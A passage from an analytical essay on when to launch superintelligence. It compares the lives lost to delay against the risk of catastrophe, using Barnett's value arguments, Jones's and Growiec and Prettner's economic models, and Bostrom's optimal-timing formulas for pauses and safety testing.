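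The critic's 0.1 allowed for other shocks during the wait, such as a war or a pandemic, that could leave the world less careful than before. The critic put the chance of such a shock at about 1% a year. Without that allowance, and with great weight on the long-term future, the critic would accept only 0.002 of a point. The table shows how dangerous AI would have to be before each of these people should want a five-year pause that halved the danger.

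| Whose exchange rate | Danger worth accepting to avoid a year's delay, in percentage points | A pause that halves the danger is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett's reading of common sense | about 1 | 10% |
| Equal count of all deaths | 0.75 | 7.5% |
| The critic, allowing for other shocks | 0.1 | 1% |
| The third participant's guess about society | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| The critic, ignoring other shocks | 0.002 | 0.02% |

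If the danger is 20%, everyone in the table should want the pause. If it is 4%, the first two should refuse it and the others should accept it, even though they would all agree on the danger and on what the pause would achieve. In that case they disagree because their values differ, so no experiment on AI systems would resolve the disagreement.

Barnett argued that what people do with their money and votes shows they care mostly about those who are alive now. Societies spend heavily on health care and medical research and very little on preventing extinction, and governments run up debts. He also cited falling birth rates. The critic answered that, by the same reasoning, people hardly mind dying of old age, since they spend even less on ageing research and often ignore simple ways to live longer. The critic's own claim was about a nearer future than Barnett supposed. It was that people care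 more about their children growing up and leading normal lives than about helping the old live to 130.

Barnett fairly replied that much medical research addresses diseases of later life, and that anti-smoking campaigns slow damage people would otherwise call ageing, though nobody markets them that way. He predicted that most people would pay a great deal for a treatment that clearly worked. The critic partly conceded the point, but still guessed that people would say they value saving children and younger adults five to ten times as highly as saving older people. A weight of ten would bring the 0.75 obtained by counting all lives equally down to near the critic's 0.1, although the result depends on the ages of the people who die waiting.

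In another exchange, Barnett tested the value of human survival with two imaginary futures. In the first, everyone alive enjoys another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, but new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first, even though humanity goes extinct in it. They probably would, but the choice only shows that people do not put the survival of the species above everything else. The first future also gives the living 98 more years and spares them the suffering, which would be enough to persuade many people who care deeply about having descendants. A better test would give the living the same lives in both futures and ask how many years they would give up for human successors.

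### When launch is likely to go badly

A simple count of deaths doesn't distinguish between dying in a catastrophe next year and dying in one ten years later. Another participant asked Barnett whether a pause might be worthwhile even if it only postponed the catastrophe. If AI were going to kill everyone in ten years, a five-year delay would extend everyone's remaining time by half. Barnett agreed that this reasoning would be right for an asteroid, but said AI is different because it could also save lives, and people would die during the delay.

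How well that reply works depends on the level of danger. The critic who proposed the five-year pause imagined an AI that would kill 70% of people on average, no matter how long its launch was delayed. The critic thought that most people who cared only about the living would then want to delay launch indefinitely, and that they would start to want this once the danger reached around 5% to 20%.

That range is less arbitrary than it looks. Suppose that waiting makes AI no safer, that the catastrophe probability is p, and that a successful launch gives each person it saves L more years of life. A one-year delay then has two effects:

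- If launch is going to fail, 8.2 billion people gain a year.
- If launch is going to succeed, 62 million people miss the cures and lose L years each.

The effects balance when p × 8.2 billion = (1 − p) × 62 million × L. If the cures add 20 years to people's lives, waiting is better when the danger exceeds about 13%. If they add 1,000 years, waiting is better only above about 88%. Someone who expects AI to end ageing can therefore accept far more danger than someone who expects it to cure a few cancers. Barnett regards accelerating AI as the more pragmatic personal choice when the danger is below about 15%, and delay as rational when it is above about 50%. In this equation, 15% corresponds to cures that add a little over 20 years. He hopes for much more than that, so by this calculation he could accept a danger well above 15%.

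### Costs and harms

Calculating the lives lost to delay doesn't settle whether delay is murder, as Andreessen charges. One of Barnett's opponents objected when he said that heavy regulation of AI would cause "grave harm". The opponent argued that harming someone is ethically different from failing to help them, and that people demand a much better excuse for harm. On this view, calling the deaths a harm puts an unfair burden on anyone who supports regulation.

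Barnett replied that if a gunman stopped a surgeon from saving your life, you would say the gunman had harmed you. He argued that a government does the same to patients when it forces AI companies to stop, and that this is quite different from merely choosing not to advance medicine.

His opponent accepted that the gunman harms the patient, but denied that force explains why. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient without using force, and the patient's family can sue. Forcing a scientist to retire harms her, but the people who might have benefited from her future discoveries have no claim against anyone. Barnett thought lawsuits were irrelevant because he was asking whether we should try to prevent the deaths. The opponent then conceded that anyone who dies is harmed, but held that the disease is responsible. The opponent argued that people have no right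 to the results of a scientist's work unless they have already paid for it, and that hardly anyone who loses a parent to cancer blames whoever last slowed down research.

The opponent has the stronger argument about the surgeon. A patient on the operating table has a particular doctor and an operation that already exists, while the dying man is waiting for an undiscovered cure from a machine that nobody has built. Drug approval is a closer comparison. When a regulator holds back a promising drug until the trials are finished, some patients die whom it would have saved. Those deaths are a serious objection to slow trials, and a good regulator counts them, but few people would call her a murderer, because she is trying to find out whether the drug kills.

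The opponent allowed Barnett to say that regulation "carries a cost of human lives", and noted that Bostrom is careful to speak of costs. Even that phrase measures losses against a world with rapid AI, when one could equally start from a world without AI and count the benefits of launching it. But winning this argument about wording does not prevent the deaths, because the same 62 million people die each year under either description. Barnett's own distinction also has the odd consequence that a law halting an AI company would harm patients, while a company that slowed down by choice would not, although the same patients would die.

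Anyone who thinks killing is much worse than failing to save has a further reason for caution, because a launch that goes wrong kills people. If one death caused by AI counts as much as ten from disease, the risk reduction needed to justify a year's delay falls from 0.75 of a percentage point to 0.075. This calculation leaves aside whether a company has any right to impose the danger. Andreessen equates failing to save people with murdering them, which rules out the extra weight. But by that standard, launching an AI with a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 82 million expected murders, 20 million more than a year's delay could cause.

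## Economic models of how much risk is worth taking

Counting only deaths leaves out the benefit economists usually stress, that AI might make people far richer. To weigh extra income against the danger of extinction, a planner has to decide how much income a year of life is worth, which depends on how quickly extra money stops improving a life. Two planners who agree on every fact about AI can disagree about how much that year is worth, so one may launch a technology the other would ban.

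### When to switch AI off

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone and aims to maximize total well-being. While AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, five times the US average of 2% over the past 150 years, but each year also carries a 1% chance of human extinction. The planner chooses only how many years to run AI before switching it off for good. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors consume the same amount every year forever.

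The planner should run AI for one more year as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply both sides, so they cancel.

Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and each extra dollar matters less to them. With 10% growth and a 1% danger, the planner stops when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of the utility function, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

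| Curvature (γ) | Years of running AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The planner with logarithmic utility accepts a one-in-three chance that everyone dies in exchange for making people 55 times richer if humanity survives. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. A planner with the same forecasts but a γ of 2 stops after four and a half years.

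The size of the danger matters just as much in this model. If the yearly danger is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should stop when v reaches 5. Americans have already passed that level, so none of the three would switch AI on. Jones calls both danger figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

### Why curvature matters so much

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, whether it takes a person from $40,000 to $80,000 or from $4 million to $8 million. Such a person would accept a coin flip that either doubled their consumption or halved it. With a γ of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and the same person would need a two-in-three chance of doubling. (The γ of 0.26 that Bostrom uses measures how fast extra years of life lose their value, so it cannot be compared with these figures.)

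Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so enough money can compensate for almost any danger. Any γ above 1 limits how good a year of life can be. With a γ of 2 and Jones's valuation of life, the average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that unlimited wealth could provide. A planner who accepts these assumptions has little reason to risk everyone's life for the remaining seventh.

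He tests this with a second model, in which the danger comes all at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a mortality hazard of 1%. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. A planner with a γ of 2 would accept a catastrophe probability of up to 4.9% for the faster growth and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. With a γ of 3, the limits are 1.9% and 2.6%. But a planner with logarithmic utility (a γ of 1) would accept any probability short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and notes that much of the economic literature concentrates on γ values above 1.

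### When AI also postpones death

The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also cures diseases. Suppose launching it cuts everyone's mortality hazard from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The planner with a γ of 2, who would accept a 4.9% risk for faster growth alone, would then accept 29%.

Longer life has this effect because, Jones says, it is "in the same units" as extinction. The planner discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and mortality adds another 1%, so a steady stream of well-being is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times its yearly amount. If mortality falls to 0.5%, the stream is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 times its yearly amount. A 25% risk of extinction would bring that back down to 50, so halving mortality justifies a risk of up to 25% even if incomes don't rise. The ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't limit this gain, because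 it comes from extra years of life rather than higher consumption each year.

For accelerationists who promise both abundance and cures, the promise of cures is therefore a much stronger argument. It should persuade almost any planner who believes it, whereas the promise of abundance should persuade only planners whose utility is close to logarithmic.

Greater patience can lower or raise the risk worth taking. Jones lowers the discount rate, after allowing for births, from 1% to −0.45%, and finds that a planner with a γ of 2 would then accept only a 3.1% risk in exchange for infinite consumption. If AI also halves mortality, the limit rises to 91%. The discount rate plus the death rate is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, which makes the future with AI about 11 times as valuable. Part of the gain comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people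 die. In a simpler example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 50%.

This planner must choose between launching now and never launching, so refusing the gamble means giving up longer lives forever. A planner who could wait for a safer launch would lose those gains only during the wait, so this result need not contradict the case for very long delays on behalf of future generations.

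Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work is still lowering the danger, but he leaves this effect out of his calculations. The last two columns of the table add it to his second model. They show how long the planners in that model should wait if the danger starts at 20% and safety work lowers it by 13% a year, as in the government's five-year plan.

| Curvature (γ) | Highest danger worth accepting if the choice is now or never: growth only | The same, with mortality halved | Best delay: growth only | The same, with mortality halved |
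|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 11 years | 7 years |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 23 years | 12 years |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 34 years | 13 years |

If the planners had to launch now or never and AI brought only growth, the first would launch at a 20% danger and the other two would refuse. If they could wait, all three would accept the five-year plan and then wait longer. Their attitudes to risk matter more when safety work is slow. If safety work removed only 1% of the danger each year and AI brought only growth, the first planner would launch today and the second would never launch, even though they agreed on every fact.

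Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* also calculated when a pause would be worthwhile. Such models are easy to get wrong even though they have few parts. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error had made his code settle on solutions that were only locally optimal, and that the corrected code found pauses worthwhile in some cases.

### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Spending on safety is another form of caution. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks what share of national income should go towards making it safer. American agencies that set safety rules value a life at about $10 million. By that measure, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year's income per head. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans responded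 to a mortality risk of about 0.3% by reducing economic activity, giving up nearly 4% of national income.

How much to spend also depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that danger, and a year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, or roughly $13,000 per American per year, which lowers the danger from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the interests of people alive today. If the planner also cares about future people equal in number to the present population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of national income.

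The effectiveness of the spending is a guess, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the danger, the removable share, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third of them. By his approximation, the first dollar spent in the main example buys about three dollars' worth of expected life. If the danger were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would buy only about 30 cents' worth, so people would do better to keep it. When Gilson (2026) interviewed him for Stanford's business school, Jones said he could not give the exact number.

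The argument does not depend on caring about the distant future. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think a democracy could not act on the appeal to future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the people now alive.

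Spending on safety research also avoids some of the conflict that delay creates. A government can tax the healthy and the rich to fund it without taking away the dying man's chance of an early cure. In the main example, ten years of heavy spending reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, about the same reduction that made a five-year delay worthwhile for the 25-year-old woman. But money can't replace delay if researchers need years of experience with systems close to the dangerous ones.

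### Impatience and lasting danger

The dangers in these examples either occur once or end when the planner switches AI off. Other dangers would last as long as the technology. For example, a superintelligent system might turn against people decades after launch, or its activities might slowly poison their environment. Whether a planner can accept a lasting danger depends on time preference.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that for a planner with no time preference, who counts every year equally, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value. A future that ends on any date, however late, has finite value and is therefore worse. A constant extinction risk of one in a thousand per year also makes the value finite, because extinction eventually becomes certain and humanity survives for an average of a thousand years. No finite improvement in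 those years can make up for losing the infinite number that would have followed.

The argument is harder to apply to a danger that people face only once. A launch with an 80% chance of success still offers an 80% chance of an infinite future, and 80% of infinity is still infinite. When both futures have infinite value, Growiec and Prettner mark the comparison as undefined.

With a positive discount rate, the far future can count for so little that early gains outweigh its loss. In the main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. The planner would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided this happened at least 196 years later. The minimum delay falls to 118 years at a discount rate of 5% and rises to 613 years at 1%. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up humanity's entire future after the next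 42 years in exchange for rapid growth until then.

If the danger comes immediately instead, the planner in the main case accepts a catastrophe probability of at most 0.28%. Everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of the discounted value of the future, so this planner considers certain extinction in 196 years about as bad as a 1-in-360 chance of extinction today.

Patience has a less obvious effect on how much immediate risk is acceptable. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a 34% risk at a discount rate of 5% and a 69% risk at 1%, because the growing wealth lies in the future and a patient planner gives it more weight. When γ is 1.5, patience mostly has the opposite effect, and the acceptable risk falls from 0.28% at a discount rate of 3% to 0.08% at 0.2%. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on well-being anyway, so AI only gets them there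 sooner, and a patient planner cares less about speed.

These limits are far stricter than those in *The A.I. Dilemma*, only partly because of curvature. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a γ of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones sets the value at six years, whatever the curvature. If the planner in Growiec and Prettner's main case valued a year of life at six years of consumption, the acceptable risk would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. Their conclusion that almost no risk is tolerable therefore depends on an extraordinarily high value of life as well as realistic risk aversion.

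They also calculate that a planner with logarithmic utility would give up as much as 87.5% of all consumption in every future year to remove a 10% danger at launch. When consumption grows by 30% a year, that loss puts people only about seven years behind where they would have been. It is therefore compatible with the same planner's willingness to accept a 45% danger if the only alternative is to do without AI.

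### How danger makes people impatient

Discount rates partly reflect the risk of death. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner separate the yearly chance that a person dies of ordinary causes, m, from the yearly chance that humanity dies out, M, and leave out every other reason for impatience. Someone who cares only about themselves values next year's well-being at (1 − m) × (1 − M) times this year's, because either kind of death would keep them from enjoying it. If m is 2.5% and M is 2%, the discount rate is about 4.5%.

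Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts the future less. If each generation replaces itself, the family survives the death of any one member, so the risk of individual death, m, drops out of the discount rate and only the risk of extinction, M, remains. Having children is a hedge against one's own death, but nothing hedges against extinction, which kills the children too. The two economists also consider the problem in evolutionary terms, where the hedge is incomplete because a child carries only half of a parent's genes.

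If the man with a year to live cares about his children in this way, his diagnosis gives him no reason to care less about how they will be living in 30 years. Learning that humanity has a 2% chance of dying out each year does give him a reason, because that leaves only a 55% chance that anyone will be alive by then. Caring less is rational in that case, but the same danger also gives him less reason to help prevent a catastrophe. When the yearly danger is 2%, humanity will last another 50 years on average, so removing a 1% danger this year saves half a year of humanity's future. When the yearly danger is 0.1%, the average is 1,000 years, and removing the same 1% danger saves ten. A higher yearly danger therefore makes prevention seem less worthwhile, and neglecting prevention raises the danger further.

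*The Paradox of Doom* allows one exception. If people believe that a measure such as a pause will permanently lower the danger, they can expect a longer future and so have more reason to make sacrifices for it. Reducing M from 2% to 0.1% would extend humanity's expected future from 50 years to 1,000. The paradox also doesn't apply if the danger is concentrated at launch. If AI is safe forever after a successful launch, the whole future depends on that one event, and believing that launch is more dangerous does not shrink the future that a safer launch would preserve. The paradox applies to people who expect one peril after another, or who think that nothing can be done.

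### One planner for everyone

A model with a single planner and a single utility function leaves out the disagreement that makes the decision difficult. Jones notes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, because extra consumption does more for them. In his formula, with a γ of 2 and AI raising everyone's consumption by 10% a year, a person who consumes $20,000 a year would want to start running AI if the yearly danger were below 4%. The average American, who consumes $40,000, would want to start only below 1.7%, and someone who consumes $80,000 only below 0.8%. These three people have the same tastes and beliefs. At a danger of 2%, a planner who acts for the average American would refuse to run AI, even though the person who consumes $20,000 would want to start.

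The models also leave out differences in health. Everyone in the second model has the same 1% annual risk of death, so it doesn't represent the 25-year-old woman or the dying man. Each person in the model also considers a 10% chance that everyone dies exactly as bad as the certain death of a random tenth of the population. Jones admits that many people feel otherwise, and that planners who agreed with them might be more cautious. The argument about children is one reason to feel this way, since a parent who dies when only a tenth of the population is killed may leave a family behind.

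The economists have reasons for simplifying. Jones wants to find out which assumptions drive the answer, and says he is not trying to settle whether to shut AI down. With one planner, he can change γ and hold everything else fixed, which would be much harder in a model of many people who disagree. Each row of his tables can also represent a different person, which shows how far people might disagree but not how they could reach a common decision.

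Growiec and Prettner use the planner as a benchmark for what an ideal decision-maker would weigh. They chose the standard utility function because it is easy to solve and interpret, and because the few earlier studies had used it. They concede that nobody knows how differences in risk aversion add up across a population, and call the area "uncharted territory". The function also uses one number to represent both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. It therefore can't describe someone who hates gambling but doesn't mind being poor now and rich later. They suggest that future work should separate the two attitudes.

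Even a benevolent planner would have to decide whether to maximise total well-being, average well-being or the well-being of the worst-off person, and any choice would differ from what some people want. Voting or compensation might produce different answers. Growiec and Prettner, who accept these difficulties, expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will actually decide, and that their careers suggest an unusually low aversion to risk. They use logarithmic utility to represent such people roughly. In their main case, replacing a γ of 1.5 with logarithmic utility raises the acceptable chance of killing everyone from 0.28% to 45%.

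## Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

The economists' planners trade income against survival. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves income aside and counts years of life, but only for people who already exist. He finds that the average person alive today should usually want superintelligence launched either at once or after a delay of a few years, even if the danger is high. The result comes from a short formula, and most of the dispute about it concerns what the formula leaves out.

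### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as some opponents do, because a person who declines to play is safe, while people will go on dying of heart disease and old age if superintelligence isn't built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book in favour of a global ban *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

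Bostrom compares the decision to that of a heart patient considering bypass surgery. Any single day without the operation is fairly safe, but the risk adds up over time. The patient has a reason to postpone surgery if a better surgeon will soon be available, but only while the improvement outweighs the chance of dying in the meantime.

"Everyone dies" means different things in the two slogans. If nobody builds superintelligence, people die one at a time and their children live on after them, whereas a failed launch leaves nobody alive. A calculation that counts only the remaining years of existing people leaves out this difference.

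The simplest version offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's mortality hazard at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

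(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. At exactly 97%, the average person can expect 42 years instead of 40, made up of a 3% chance of 1,400 years and a 97% chance of none.

The figure is much lower under other assumptions. The first two rows of this table are Bostrom's, and the others follow from the formulas in his appendices.

| What launch offers, and how people value it | Highest danger worth accepting, now or never |
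|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all valued equally | 97% |
| Only 60 years, all valued equally | 33% |
| 1,400 years, with a risk aversion of 0.26 | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life after launch twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with a risk aversion of 0.26 as well | 61% |

Time preference lowers the 97% figure more than risk aversion does. At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years today and one of 1,400 years is worth only about 33, so the longer life is worth less than twice what people already have. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the 33rd century as much as next year.

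### Choosing a date

In practice people could launch later, after more safety work. The best date depends on four quantities:

- p₀ is the catastrophe probability if launch happened today.
- r is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. If safety work removes 10% of the danger each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
- m₀ is the mortality hazard before launch. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 0.025.
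- m₁ is the mortality hazard after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.

Suppose the danger has fallen to p and people consider waiting slightly longer. During the extra time a fraction of them die, at the rate m₀, and each of those loses a chance of 1 − p of a very long life. The survivors gain because the danger falls at the rate r × p. They also live through the extra time itself, which is a small gain next to 1,400 years. The losses and gains balance when

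m₀ × (1 − p) = r × p + m₁

or, rearranged, when p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). People should wait until the danger has come down to that level and then launch. The time this takes is the best delay, D:

D = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the danger is already low enough and the best delay is zero.

If safety work cuts the danger by 10% a year, the average person should want AI launched once the danger has fallen to 18.6%. Reaching that level takes 0.67 years, or eight months, from a starting danger of 20%, and 9.4 years from 50%. The table gives the best delay for other values.

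| Yearly safety progress | Danger at which to stop waiting | Best delay from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

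(The online version of Bostrom's paper gives 14.3 years for a danger of 95% and progress of 1%, where his formula gives 31.4. It looks like a copying error from the cell beside it.)

The model recommends a long wait only when the danger starts very high and safety work makes slow but not hopeless progress. If progress is fast, the necessary work is done within a few years. If it is very slow, the deaths during a delay outweigh the reduction in danger, so the model recommends launching even at a danger as high as 69%. A cautious person might instead expect slow safety work to be a reason to wait longer.

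Bostrom cites a predecessor to his method, a minimalist model that Binder published in 2021. Binder weighed the danger of launching superintelligence against other dangers that a successful launch would remove, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He aimed to maximise humanity's chance of survival, so his background hazard is the yearly chance of human extinction. If that chance is 0.1% and safety work removes 10% of the launch danger each year, humanity should wait to launch until the launch danger is about 1%.

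Binder also noticed that most people care more about their own survival, or that of their own country or ideals, than about humanity's. Their background hazard is much higher, so they should accept larger gambles. Putting Bostrom's 2.5% into Binder's model raises the acceptable danger from 1% to 19%, almost the same as in Bostrom's own model. Binder concluded from the gap between these two thresholds that spreading a safety technique may sometimes raise the risk of extinction. Suppose a company will launch once the danger falls to 19%, the danger is now 30%, and a researcher publishes a technique that halves it. The company now launches at 15%, although humanity would do better to wait. The technique has raised the risk if, without it, a government would have had time to step in and make the company wait until the danger was below 15%.

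### How many people die while waiting

Bostrom's mortality hazard of 2.5% a year is much too high for a short delay. It would mean 205 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion. The introduction to the same paper gives the usual figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is 0.75% of the population a year.

The discrepancy comes from the constant hazard, which moves many deaths that are decades away into the next few years. This has little effect on the choice between now and never but a large effect on the case for a five-year delay, because deaths during those five years are the only loss from waiting.

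With a death rate of 0.75% and safety progress still at 10% a year, the danger at which people should stop waiting falls from 18.6% to 6%. If the danger starts at 20%, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years, or to roughly ten years if the death rate rises as today's population ages.

The government's five-year plan, which would cut the danger from 20% to 10%, shows how much depends on this one input:

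| Yearly hazard before launch | Life expectancy if launch happens now | Under the five-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, as in Bostrom's model | 1,120 years | 1,117 years |
| 0.75%, the actual death rate | 1,120 years | 1,219 years |

With the death rate Bostrom assumes, the plan is slightly worse for the average person than an immediate launch, and a delay of about two years would be better than either. With the actual death rate, the plan adds almost a century to average life expectancy. This correction doesn't change his formula or the fact that people die during each year of waiting, but it does invalidate the short delays he derives from the formula for moderate dangers.

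### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom extends the model in several ways, starting with pure time preference. If people discount the future at a yearly rate ρ, they should stop waiting when the danger falls to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + ρ + r), which is always lower than the threshold without discounting. Impatient people therefore wait longer, because the only benefit in this version is extra years in the distant future.

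Discounting the future can shorten the best delay instead of lengthening it if superintelligence also improves the quality of life. Suppose the danger starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of it each year. If superintelligence only lengthens life, a 3% discount rate extends the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. If it also makes each year after launch twice as good, the same rate shortens the best delay from 9.2 years to 6.7.

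Impatience hastens launch only if life afterwards would be sufficiently better, and the improvement needed depends on how fast safety work progresses. By Bostrom's formula, life would have to be more than 23% better if safety work progresses at 10% a year, and 3.4 times as good if it progresses at 1%. At the slower rate, waiting barely changes the odds, and impatience mainly reduces the present value of life after launch.

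Even a limitless improvement in life after launch would not justify launching regardless of the danger. As that improvement grows, the acceptable danger approaches (m₀ + ρ) ÷ (m₀ + ρ + r), which is 34% at a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress. At those rates, someone who expected paradise but faced a 50% danger should still wait three and a half years, because the delay improves the chance of reaching it.

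Risk aversion lengthens the delay. With Bostrom's curvature of 0.26, a life ten times as long is worth about five and a half times as much, so the prospect of a long life justifies less risk of losing everything. Each row of the table adds an assumption to those above it. The table uses safety progress of 10% a year and Bostrom's hazard of 2.5%.

| Assumptions | Danger at launch, if people wait | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% |
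|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discounting at 3% | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | 24.7% | none | 6.7 years |
| Risk aversion of 0.26 | 18–21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

None of these changes is large, and Bostrom takes this as evidence for his general conclusion. But they all assume his mortality hazard. With the actual death rate of 0.75%, the third row's 24.7% becomes 15.5%, and a person who starts at 20% should wait about two and a half years instead of launching at once. The correction is smaller here than in the simplest model because time preference is now much of the reason not to wait.

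The calculation also assumes fairly mild risk aversion. The published estimates behind it range from about 0.15 to 0.35 and concern ordinary lifespans, so applying them to 1,400 years is a long extrapolation. Another standard utility function that Bostrom tries can recommend noticeably more caution when the possible gain is very large. The main function also gives an odd result. If safety work removes only a thousandth of the danger each year, it implies that people facing a 20% danger should wait 3.1 days. This is because it counts only life from today onwards, so somebody killed by an immediate launch has lived for zero years, and the first few days above zero are worth more than any that follow.

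### A short pause at the end

So far the rate of safety progress has stayed constant. Bostrom argues that it would probably jump once a system ready for launch existed, because researchers could then test the real thing instead of guessing what it would be like, and could use it to help with the research. Later the easy discoveries would run out. He models this as a sequence:

| Time after the system exists | Danger removed, as a yearly rate |
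|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% |
| Next year | 25% |
| Next five years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | 2% |

The first two periods together last less than 16 months and remove 48% of the danger. At the steady rate of 10% a year, the same reduction would take more than six years. If the system existed today and the danger were 20%, the best pause would last 1.3 years, until the end of the second period. Many of the best pauses in this model last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, because waiting stops being worthwhile when safety work slows down. Those lengths come from Bostrom's guesses about when progress would slow, and nobody has data on that.

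If planners can also control how quickly the system arrives, the best plan in the model is often to build it faster and then pause before launching. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose a system would normally arrive in five years, and safety work removes 5% of the danger each year until then. If the danger today is 50%, the best plan is to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch when the danger has fallen to about 26%.

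That advice depends on the pause happening. If no pause were possible, his formula would have the same planners spend all five years building the system, even if they weren't risk-averse. A company that hurried and then could not stop would be launching at 50%. Bostrom observes that competition drives the early stage, and that any one developer's lead over the others is a few months. He thinks people may have more control over the final stage, since company leaders and governments may be thinking harder by then. The model includes no chance that they fail to stop, so it can't be used to judge whether hurrying is wise when that chance is large.

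Using safety tests to decide when to launch would work better than fixing any date in advance. In another version of the calculation, the planners do not know how dangerous the system is, so they begin by giving equal weight to seven possible chances of catastrophe between 1% and 99%. They test the system each time safety work has removed another fifth of the remaining danger. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a strong warning. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures.

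In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average danger at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average danger from 15.4% to 16.9%, which the planners accept because they launch about two years sooner. Bostrom notes that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

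The best length for a pause also depends on how fast people are dying when the system arrives. If ordinary medicine had by then cut everyone's annual risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, a discount rate of 1.5% and a starting danger of 50% could justify a pause of nearly 15 years. Bostrom also considers a case where people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for launch with about the same risk of dying first as they now face in less than ten years. If weaker AI systems made war or engineered diseases more likely, the best pause would be shorter.

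### When a pause goes wrong

In the formula, a planner can set the launch date. Bostrom stresses that nobody has such control, and lists ways that trying to pause could do harm. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Research might move to less careful countries or to the military. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards might be more sudden and therefore more dangerous. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

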